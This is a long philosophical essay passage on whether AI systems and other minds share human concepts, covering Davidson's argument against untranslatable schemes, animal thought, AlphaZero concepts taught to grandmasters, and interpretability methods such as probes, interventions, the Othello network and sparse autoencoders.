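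Suppose an observer thinks that close agreement among language models is 95 per cent likely if the world leads every learner to the same concepts, and 90 per cent likely if the models just pick up human categories. Finding close agreement then multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Close agreement among learners with no access to human categories would be much stronger evidence.

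Vision networks are less independent than they seem. People choose what to photograph, and they usually put it in the middle of the picture. Ordinary cameras record three bands of colour to suit human eyes, which may partly explain why the layout of colours in photographs resembles human perception. A camera built for bees would record ultraviolet. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware, so networks might converge even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

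The methods may also assume part of the answer. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning networks and extracting concepts from them implicitly assume that a common process generates all the observations and that learning recovers it. Such a method could still fail, so its success is some evidence of shared concepts, but it isn't designed to find learners that divide up the world differently.

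AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, although people invented chess. Honeybees are better still in one respect, since humans taught their ancestors nothing. Bees can learn the relations *same* and *above*, which shows that a nervous system very different from ours can pick up such concepts. But the experimenters chose those relations and rewarded the bees for using them, so we don't know whether bees would sort things this way for their own purposes.

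### Perceptual, theoretical and specialised concepts

Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts may depend on the kind of concept. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo asks whether a machine more capable than us would think in terms we couldn't follow, and gives different answers for perceptual, theoretical and specialised concepts.

Perceptual concepts apply to things we can see or touch, such as dogs and chairs, and to simple qualities such as roundness. Del Rivo thinks it unlikely that a machine's versions of these concepts would become stranger as it improved. Once a machine can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do so than by the features that people use. He assumes a machine that has already learned to pick out what we call dogs, and doesn't claim that every capable learner would do so.

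A creature with different senses and needs could have different perceptual concepts from ours. A dog's scent stays on a path after the dog has gone, so a creature that lives mainly by smell might treat the dog and its trail as a single long thing that fades at one end. It might have no concept of a chair, because it never sits. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem wouldn't guarantee a translation between its concepts and ours, since it doesn't observe the same things we do.

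Churchland (1988) argued that even creatures with our senses could observe the world differently. In his view, the kinds of thing we think we observe are just one of indefinitely many sets that human sense organs allow, and some theoretical frameworks are much better than others. A person who knows some meteorology may look at a line of cloud and see a cold front, where someone else sees only bad weather. If Churchland is right, a better theory could change perceptual concepts too, and Del Rivo's distinction between perceptual and theoretical concepts would be less secure.

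Del Rivo expects theoretical and mathematical concepts to become alien. People have replaced their fundamental physics several times since the ancient Greeks, but they still recognise dogs in much the same way. He gives three reasons why concepts might become unfamiliar. There may be many equally good ways to divide up reality, other concepts may be more useful than ours, and the world may be very unlike our picture of it. The need to save computation favours familiar concepts. Working out a cannonball's path takes far more computation with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, so a machine that knew better physics might still use classical mechanics for cannonballs.

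Minsky chose arithmetic as his best example of an idea that aliens would share. This can be reconciled with Del Rivo's prediction about mathematics, because Minsky's argument covers the simplest ideas, which any search would find early, while Del Rivo is thinking of mathematics that nobody has invented yet. An alien could count as we do and still prove theorems about structures we have never thought of.

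A mind with much better physics than ours might still be able to understand our concepts. Physicists who think about molecules can still calculate a temperature, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who build their theories on natural latents can expect later theories to preserve them. The translation may not work in reverse, just as nobody can recover a list of coin flips from the coin's bias. An observer might therefore be able to work out the values of all her own concepts from an alien's states and still not know which concepts the alien was using.

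Specialised concepts serve a particular activity. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess, because the concept of a pawn consists of rules about what players may do with it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that a very capable machine would keep inventing such concepts for activities people have never thought about. Huh and colleagues make a similar exception for special-purpose systems, which may find shortcuts that suit a single task and have little to do with the rest of reality.

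Some of SmartCredit's neurons may respond to combinations of facts about applicants that matter only for predicting an assessor's score. An observer has a good chance of understanding such a neuron because she knows the program's task. With an alien, she would first have to find out what it was doing, and she might need its concepts to describe that.

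## Concepts that we do not have

An observer has to state a creature's beliefs in her own words, so if the creature uses a concept she lacks, her best interpretation will have a gap. But a gap could also mean that she has mistaken a habit or a coincidence for a thought, so she needs some way to tell the two cases apart.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that we could never have good reason to believe in minds whose concepts were wholly unlike ours. He attacked the idea that people organise experience through "conceptual schemes" that may differ too much for anyone to translate between them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds, and the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated". Davidson pointed out that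 Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described the old science in modern terms.

Davidson held that two people could have different conceptual schemes only if their languages could not be fully translated into each other. Translation could fail for every significant part of a language or for only some of it.

Suppose we meet beings who make noises at each other that we can't translate. One could quickly argue that we could never have evidence that the noises were an untranslatable language, because any evidence that we couldn't interpret them would also be evidence that they weren't speech. Davidson thought this was true but needed support, because otherwise he would simply be making translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

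Someone might reply with a chain of translations, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they said so, we should wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

He then asked what else could make something a conceptual scheme. Common answers are that a scheme organises the world or that it fits the evidence. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to pick out things in the world. If it picked out the same things as ours, we could translate much of it. And a theory that fitted all possible evidence would be true. So a completely alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

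Davidson thought we couldn't make sense of this description. By Tarski's test, a theory of truth for a language must pair each of its sentences with a translation, as the theory for German paired "Schnee ist weiß" with "snow is white". We can't do this for a language we can't translate. Davidson concluded that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

This last step is open to doubt. A visitor to a mathematics department may hear that a certain lemma is true, and understand this, without being able to state the lemma. Davidson could answer that she might learn to state it. But then his argument would depend on what she could learn, and he hasn't shown that we could learn every language. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) offers counterexamples to his inference from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes", and argues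 that he equivocates. Haddock reports that most philosophers think the paper fails.

Davidson was much more relaxed about small failures of translation. He accepted that one language may have a predicate with no match in another. We can understand such a failure because we know from the rest of the translation what the speakers are talking about. The visitor who lacks the reindeer herder's concept of crusted snow, for example, can still translate most of what the herder says about snow, sledges and reindeer.

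But Davidson doubted that we could always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. His example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" for boats like this one. If he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. Davidson thought that no general principle could settle the choice in every case, and that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were *radically* different from ours. He added that we can't intelligibly say that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme either.

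His argument therefore allows for a mind with some concepts we can't express, as long as we understand much of the rest.

### People who stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who are a useful test of Davidson's quick argument. Suppose one of them listens to two engineers on the telephone and can't translate their talk of shear and resonance. By the quick argument, this failure should make her suspect that this part of the call isn't speech.

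She would be wrong, and she could have evidence of it. The engineers are building a bridge from opposite banks. After a long call, both crews change what they are doing, and weeks later the halves meet. When the line is down one day, the crews make changes that don't match. She can reasonably infer that the engineers were telling each other something, although she can't say what.

Davidson could answer that she understands the engineers when they talk about lunch and the rain. Her failure to understand them is only partial, so Nagel's example doesn't refute the claim about wholly untranslatable languages. But it shows that a partial failure could be permanent. The failure also runs in one direction, since the engineers can understand everything she says. Davidson mentioned such asymmetries at the start of his paper and set them aside.

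Haddock suggests that Davidson was really arguing against the idea of two viewpoints so different that nobody could understand both from a third. The engineers already understand both viewpoints, so on this reading Davidson isn't clearly committed to denying that some beings could have thoughts we can't understand.

McDowell has more difficulty accepting such beings. He holds that all facts are thinkable and that only living, embodied creatures can think, which seems to imply that embodied creatures must be able to think every fact. Haddock objects that having a body might itself prevent a creature from thinking some facts. McDowell says that a person can have a belief about a particular object only if it has affected her causally in a suitable way, and there might be objects that could never affect an embodied creature in that way. We could refer to them as "the objects we can't single out",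 but we couldn't think about any one of them.

McDowell has replied that he isn't being arrogant, because he doesn't claim that our concepts at any particular time cover the whole world, and improving them is hard work that calls for something like humility. His reply addresses concepts we haven't developed yet, but not those we could never acquire. Nagel's nine-year-olds will never understand resonance, however long they work at it. McDowell also appeals to Davidson's paper, but Haddock finds nothing in McDowell's writing to show that Davidson's argument rules out Nagel's possibility. Haddock concludes that McDowell would have to stop treating embodiment as essential to being a thinker.

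An observer who can't express a creature's thought today can't tell from that failure whether she could ever learn to express it, so she has to try.

### The dog and the bone

Dogs may have thoughts that we can't express. In "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979), the philosopher Stephen Stich considered a dog that seems to believe there is a bone buried in the yard. The dog wants the bone and digs in the right place, so it has a state that works with its desires much as a belief does. But a person who has the concept of a bone knows that bones come from inside animals and that a plastic copy isn't one. The dog knows nothing about skeletons, and it might bury the plastic copy too.

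We could try "a chewable thing is in the yard", but the dog doesn't have our concept of chewing or of a yard either. Stich thought that every sentence we tried would bring in connections that the dog doesn't make. The dog's state works too much like a belief for us to dismiss it, but it is odd to attribute a belief when we can't say what it is.

In "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), Jacob Beck asked why it is so hard to say what animals think if they really do have contentful thoughts. He thought the explanation was likely to involve the format of those thoughts rather than a lack of the right words. Animals' thoughts may not be structured like sentences, in which case inventing new words would not be enough to express them.

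Many animals have a sense of number that is hard to describe with our number concepts. They can estimate how many dots or pecks there are, but how well they tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. An animal that easily distinguishes 20 from 40 may be unable to distinguish 39 from 40. If it sees 40 dots, "There are forty" is too precise a description of what it thinks, because a person who thinks this can also think that there is one more than thirty-nine. "There are about forty" doesn't help much, since it still uses the exact number forty to describe the estimate.

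Beck has argued that states of this kind also fail Evans's generality constraint. The animal may be able to represent 20 as fewer than 40, and 39 as fewer than 80, but not 39 as fewer than 40. If we introduced the word "blorty" for its state on seeing 40 dots, we could form sentences that express nothing the animal can think, such as "thirty-nine is fewer than blorty".

Still, we can say what causes such a state, which quantities it distinguishes and how it affects the animal's choices. An interpreter who can't translate a thought may be able to describe it in detail.

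### Data mining and strange maps

Cappelen and Dever describe two imaginary AI systems that raise the same two difficulties, missing words and unfamiliar structure. In their first example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining program medical records, weather data, court rulings, social media posts and the GPS tracks of local traffic. According to its output, a crucial factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure.

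The factor might be an undiscovered disease, in which case we would only need to name it. But it might cut across all our categories, including "disease" and "weather". Even then we would know what sort of content we were missing. The program sorts things by whether they have the factor, so it is using something like a predicate, which we might learn from enough examples.

The list of patients, birds and weather may remind us of Lewis's jumbled object. A program that searches enormous amounts of data will find some accidental patterns. If the factor keeps predicting early deaths in new towns, the researchers have reason to think they lack a concept; otherwise, the program probably found a coincidence.

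The second example is a mapmaking program that is free to change its methods. It adopts projections that we find less and less natural, uses a geometry unlike that of ordinary space, and mixes distance with time and politics. Its symbols have meaning only in relation to each other. Eventually we might not recognise its output as a map. We would be missing a whole way of representing things, and we could not work out from any list of examples which part of the output matched them.

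Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail with such systems. We might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories sorted them the same way. Or the system might have no beliefs or desires, and the method needs a subject that has both. The first reason is compatible with what Davidson said about partial failure. The second applies better to a program that sorts medical records than to one that pursues goals in changing circumstances, because an observer can test attributions of goals to the latter against its behaviour.

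### Bridging and integration

If we can't translate a system's output, we might find content of our own that is close enough, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. People may already do this with each other. The logician Gottlob Frege thought two speakers were unlikely to attach exactly the same sense to a name, but could communicate if the senses were similar. Our content might also overlap with the system's, just as a description of a painting captures only some of what the painting represents.

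Suppose the data-mining program flags 200 of the 1,000 houses in a town. Of the flagged houses, 180 are damp, as are 20 of the others. If we read the flag as "damp", we will be right about 960 of the houses. But if people fall ill in the 20 flagged houses that are dry, and stay well in the 20 damp houses that aren't flagged, this seemingly good bridge fails in exactly the houses where the flag predicts illness better than dampness does.

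A bridge can also connect contents that have little in common but play similar roles. A person who says "ouch" expresses pain but doesn't report anything. We can map "ouch" to the report "I am in pain", which gives a listener most of what she needs. Cappelen and Dever call this "communication*", since it may not strictly be communication. They apply the idea to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure a human being. We can't give a machine that rule if it has no concept of injury, but it might have a different concept that depends on whether people's lives go well.

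The alternative to bridging is integration, in which we learn the system's concept and start using it ourselves. The easiest way to begin is to invent a word, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". We could define it as "having whatever feature makes the program's red light flash", but we would learn very little about the concept. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and still not know what they mean.

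They contrast this with what they call metasemantic deference, in which the word means the feature itself. Our reliance on the program explains how the word got that meaning, but isn't part of the meaning. People seem to do something similar when they use the word "elm" without being able to recognise one, relying on experts to settle which trees it applies to. It isn't clear that this works with a machine. Perhaps we can defer only to someone we respect as knowing more about the subject, and a machine may not be a suitable object of respect, or may not have knowledge. Or perhaps human deference can fix the meanings only of human words.

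Even successful deference might not be enough for an interpreter. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can use the word "elm" correctly in conversation, but she would learn little about how an elm expert thinks by repeating the word. To understand how the program thinks, we would need to be able to apply "gloobish" to new cases, or at least see what makes a case gloobish.

### Whether the grounds of content could be alien

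Cappelen and Dever go further and suggest that an AI system's states may get their content from different kinds of facts than ours do, which they call alien metasemantics. This is separate from alien content, since a system's states could have the same content as ours even if different kinds of facts gave them that content.

Cappelen and Dever argue that what gives words their meaning could vary even among people. On a popular theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. This is partly because of how we treat names. We could have ignored such chains and let each name refer to whoever best fitted the speaker's description. An AI system's words might get their meaning in yet another way. For example, the language model GPT-3 learned from text collected by a web archive called Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what "snow is white" means when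 GPT-3 produces it might depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text.

If we allow that meaning can have non-human grounds, it is hard to know where to stop. In one imagined case, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that those are the grounds of *human* meaning, and that a rock means things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

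Cappelen and Dever agree that Alex owes us an explanation, and they compare meaning to a recession. People without banks or jobs could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not because they all needed haircuts. We can tell the difference because a recession is a kind of economic slowdown, and only a fall in bartering could amount to one. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, its grounds must explain why a state is true in some situations and false in others, which the position of the quartz can't do.

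We might not be able to assume that a very alien system's contents consist of truth conditions. In that case, Cappelen and Dever ask what content is *for*. They imagine an AI system that guides the world economy and whose outputs stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. We could count these probabilities as contents if they helped us assess how well the system did its job, much as a person's beliefs help us assess her actions. If nothing in the system served even this purpose, they would look for something more general, and they see no limit to how far we might have to generalize.

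This is a reasonable way to begin, but it supports *alien* metasemantics less than it first appears to. Suppose the quartz in Alex's rock clouded over whenever it snowed. We would then have some reason to say that the rock indicated snow, and an ordinary informational theory would explain why. A more general version of our own theories would probably cover the grounds that we could recognise as grounds of content. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that it may be largely a matter of terminology whether we speak of several metasemantic theories or of one general theory with different cases. The further a system is from anything such a theory could cover, the less reason we have to say that its states have content.

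### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess concepts that people lacked and teach them to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero was a good choice because it plays better than any human, but it isn't completely alien. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. These shared concepts give an interpreter the background of agreement that Davidson thought interpretation required.

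Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that each one corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, on the neurons in one layer of the network. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for weights that gave a higher total along the preferred line than along the worse ones:

*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step*

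Here z⁺ is the layer's activations on the preferred line, z⁻ is its activations on a worse line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the weights on two neurons are 2 and −1, activations of 0.9 and 0.2 give 1.6, while activations of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.4. Among the weights that met the condition, the researchers chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most neurons out. They also reversed the inequality to look for concepts that a plan was designed to avoid.

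They searched positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training. Then they filtered the results in two ways:

- To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
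- To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

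| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In a puzzle for one of the eight, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That is normally a bad trade, and White would have been lost without the pawn move. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

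With four players and about 50 puzzles at each stage, chance could have affected the totals considerably. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The players may also have learned simply to look for moves that seemed unnatural, which would have raised their scores on several concepts at once. The researchers think players this experienced are less likely to do this than weaker ones.

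A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the matter. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks. Networks trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than networks trained on random positions. But the concept-trained networks also improved more on *random* positions, so even their improvement seems to have been partly general.

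It is also uncertain whether these concepts were alien. A concept may be rare in human games because people understand it but think it is a bad idea. Schut and colleagues describe the queen-sacrifice concept as a new combination of strategies that players already know. They also admit they can't say exactly what its examples have in common. If a long enough description in ordinary chess terms would capture the concept, then our existing concepts can express it, though clumsily.

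The study also cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. The researchers discarded any concept that the student network couldn't learn, and they recruited the people most likely to understand the rest. The test on the student network would probably have ruled out any concept that would leave us in the position of Nagel's nine-year-olds.

### New words for machine concepts

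Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. They point out that chess players can discuss each other's games quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". A useful new word must be general enough to apply often but specific enough to be informative.

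Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would guard against wishful thinking. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new word would also help with the label on Lucie's credit score.

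To show how the proposal could work, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the embeddings of these words, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own idea of a good answer, so people could use it in a prompt and study the output.

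Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any concept by combining words we already have, but say the descriptions could be very long. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support their title's claim that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary. If long descriptions are enough, we can understand it that way, just inconveniently. They also recognise that we can refer to a concept without understanding it, which is the problem with "gloobish".

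A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the method on more concepts, including flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers asked models to explain the new words in ordinary English, then tested each explanation by substituting it for the new word in a prompt and checking whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Some explanations passed, but the researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had much the same effect on the model as the new word, though the two seemed unrelated to a human reader. An explanation can therefore pass this test without helping us understand the concept.

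### Sharing a board with AlphaZero

The grandmasters learned in much the way McDowell describes. They could see the whole board from the start, as Kurt's interpreter could see the rain, but they couldn't see the point of some of AlphaZero's moves. They worked out what the moves were for by looking at positions, without being shown the weights. One explained that a queen move stopped a black knight from reaching a good square and would be useful if White later advanced a certain pawn. He could assess these reasons for himself. A researcher who had only the list of weights could have picked out the concept without seeing any of them.

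But AlphaZero did much less than a conversation partner would. It didn't notice when a player was puzzled or try another example, and the players needed only its recorded calculations. They may have come to evaluate some positions as it did, but nothing they thought changed how it evaluated them. So if the players did learn its concepts, neither Davidson's triangle nor Gadamer's conversation is necessary for learning a concept from another system, at least for people who already have a language.

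The players also needed outside-in work to know where to look. Schut and colleagues found the concepts by calculation, without first deciding what any of them was about. They did assume, among other things, that AlphaZero was trying to win and that its concepts took the form of weights on neurons. These assumptions were enough to collect examples that a person could learn from, and the player who learned from them could then express some of what the researchers had only located.

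Chess makes this unusually easy because the player and the machine have the same board, rules and aim. People who wanted to learn the data-mining program's factor could look at the patients, the birds and the weather, and they would know that the program's task was to explain early deaths. With the map-making program, they might not know which features of the world to look at or what would count as understanding the map.

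## Finding concepts inside a neural network

Schut and colleagues could search for AlphaZero's chess concepts because they had a complete record of its activity. Researchers can get the same kind of record for any network whose files they have. But the record is a list of numbers, and researchers eventually have to match some of those numbers with their own concepts.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three ways to find concepts inside a neural network. A researcher can choose inputs that involve a concept, such as sentences about cats, and look for activity that goes with them. She can score the network's outputs for the concept and search for activity that raises the score. Or she can let a program find regularities in the activity, then decide for herself which concepts they match. She therefore uses her own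 concepts in each method, whether to choose the inputs, score the outputs or label the regularities.

### Training a probe

Researchers who start from chosen inputs often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property of the input from the network's activity. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the usual procedure. To find out whether a language model represents the difference between true and false sentences, for example, a researcher runs the model on sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activity in one layer, and labels each recording true or false. She then trains the probe on the recordings and labels, without giving it the sentences.

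The simplest probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. With two neurons, whose activations are x₁ and x₂, the probe calculates

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b*

*probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))*

Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. If training produces weights of 4 and −4 and a constant of 0, activations of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8, which converts to a 94 per cent probability of "true". Activations of 0.3 and 0.8 give a score of −2, which converts to 12 per cent. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

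If the probe does well, the activity correlates with the researcher's labels, but there may be several reasons for this. A probe with many weights can succeed partly by memorising. *Probes and Validity*, a set of research notes, describes a control in which the researcher assigns random labels to words and trains a second probe to recover them. Those labels mean nothing, so the second probe can only memorise. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success is poor evidence about the model.

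The labels may also fit a different property. Friedman and Duede suggest that a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe. If the two properties coincide on 980 of 1,000 sentences, a perfect detector of expert opinion would score 98 per cent as a detector of truth. Only the other 20 sentences could show which property the probe detects.

Similarly, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, which was trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues may explain why. They concluded that language models have two directions related to truth, where a direction is a fixed pattern across the neurons. One tracks truth in general, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, each direction gives a sentence a value of +1 or −1.

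| Sentence | General direction | Direction that depends on negation |
|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | +1 | +1 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | −1 | −1 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary | +1 | −1 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | −1 | +1 |

We can't tell the two directions apart using only affirmative sentences, just as we couldn't tell a goal from a habit by watching the walker go north. A probe that relied on the second direction would be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one. Marks and Tegmark found a more general structure for truth in sufficiently large models, which carried over from one set of sentences to another. Friedman and Duede report that researchers still disagree about whether such models have beliefs.

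### Changing the activity

A network can also carry information that it never uses. A probe might detect Lucie's neighbourhood from the 13,483 in SmartCredit's middle neuron even if that number had no effect on her credit score. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher can intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes to match.

Chalmers discusses a well-known 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. The language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model stopped giving this answer, then restored the original activity in different layers. Apart from the last layer, restoring a certain middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back. When they altered that layer to make the model answer "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see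 the tower.

Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This seemed to change a belief, but other researchers found the change fragile. When they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method also treated "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could complete a sentence that started with either the tower or the city, so the edit may have changed something narrower than a belief.

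Probes look for information that reaches a state, while interventions look for what the state does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires both, and adds a third requirement. Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to choose between "is" and "are". To show that some of its activity represents the subject as plural, a researcher would need evidence of three things:

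- Information: the activity differs in a reliable way between singular and plural subjects, so a probe can tell them apart.
- Use: the model relies on this information. If the researcher removes it and leaves the rest of the activity as it was, the model should get worse at choosing the verb.
- Misrepresentation: the activity can be wrong. If she changes it to the pattern for a singular subject, the model should write "is", and the false pattern should explain the mistake.

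The third requirement addresses the problem of error that the coin detector raised. Harding's researcher can say that the altered state is wrong about the keys, because later layers process it as they process singular subjects. Chalmers thinks this requirement doesn't help determine a state's content, and is better understood as a test that any theory of content should pass.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes attributions less general. It also denies that misrepresentation must explain failure. For example, a person can catch every train with a watch that runs ten minutes fast, or miss them all by reading the wrong column of an accurate timetable. This is a good objection to making success or failure part of the *definition* of representation, but a researcher can still use the model's mistakes as evidence.

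All three tests start from a property the researcher has chosen. The activity might track whether the noun ends in "s" rather than whether it is plural, and "keys" would give the same results either way. She can find out by trying "children", but only if she thinks of that possibility.

### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

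In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on such lists without giving it the board. They then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at this, but more flexible ones did well. Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", meaning belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

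Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose one number in the network, *m*, is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another number, *t*, is +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does.

| Disc belongs to | Next to move | *m* | *t* | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player about to move | Black | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Player about to move | White | +1 | −1 | White |
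| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | White |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only *m*. A linear probe for "black" would have to score above zero in both black cases and below zero in both white ones. Its score is *am + ct + b*, where *a*, *c* and *b* are constants set during training. The two black scores add up to 2*b*, and so do the two white scores. Since 2*b* can't be both above and below zero, the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

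The colour is the product of *m* and *t*, and a linear probe can't multiply them. A flexible probe can, so its success shows only that the network contains the information needed to compute the colour. The network itself may never compute it. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason, since they can detect a property only if the network has already done most of the computation.

As Chalmers describes it, Li and colleagues could also change the network's activity for a black disc on a certain square to the activity for a white one, and the network's moves then suited the altered board. This intervention is much better evidence than a probe alone. On any single turn, however, changing black to white also changes "mine" to "yours", or the reverse. To separate the two readings, a researcher would have to make the same change to the activity on both players' turns. The network should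 then treat the disc as the opponent's on every turn if the new pattern means "yours", but only on black's turns if it means "white".

Friedman and Duede use the Othello network to show how easily researchers project their own concepts. People describe the discs by colour, so researchers looked for colour first. But probing also revealed the mistake, and within a year "mine" and "yours" had replaced colour as a better description. This makes sense in hindsight, because the same rule about trapping discs then applies on every turn, whichever colour is moving.

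The original results are several years old and concern a small network. Friedman and Duede report that Yuan and Søgaard found in 2025 that some of the most important results generalise. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give a teleological account of why such states could be about the board. Tracking the board helps the network predict legal moves, so training on prediction could preserve states that carry information about the board, and thereby give them their content. They make this claim tentatively, and think it is most plausible for board games and other domains with formal rules.

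Othello is also unusually easy to study because the researcher can work out the true position from any list of moves, so she always has correct labels for her probe. She has no comparable way to get labels for most of what a language model might represent.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder postpones the choice of concepts. It is a separate small network that takes in the activity of one layer and tries to produce the same activity again. Between its input and output is a much larger set of units, of which only a few may be active at a time. Training commonly tries to make the following total small:

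*error in rebuilding the activity + λ × total activity of the units*

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises the total activity of the autoencoder's units. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder has a unit A for the pattern (1, 0), a unit B for (0, 1), and a unit C for (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 of A plus 4 of B, or as 5 of C. The first option has a total activity of 7 and the second 5, so training favours C.

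The best-known example is a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Chalmers examines this study at length. One middle layer of the model has somewhat more than 10,000 activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The study's largest autoencoder represented these activations with 34 million units, only about 100 of which were active at once.

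To label a unit, researchers identify what the passages that activate it most have in common. One unit, which nobody had been looking for, responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that unit's pattern in the model, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. The unit therefore passed both a test of information and a test of use.

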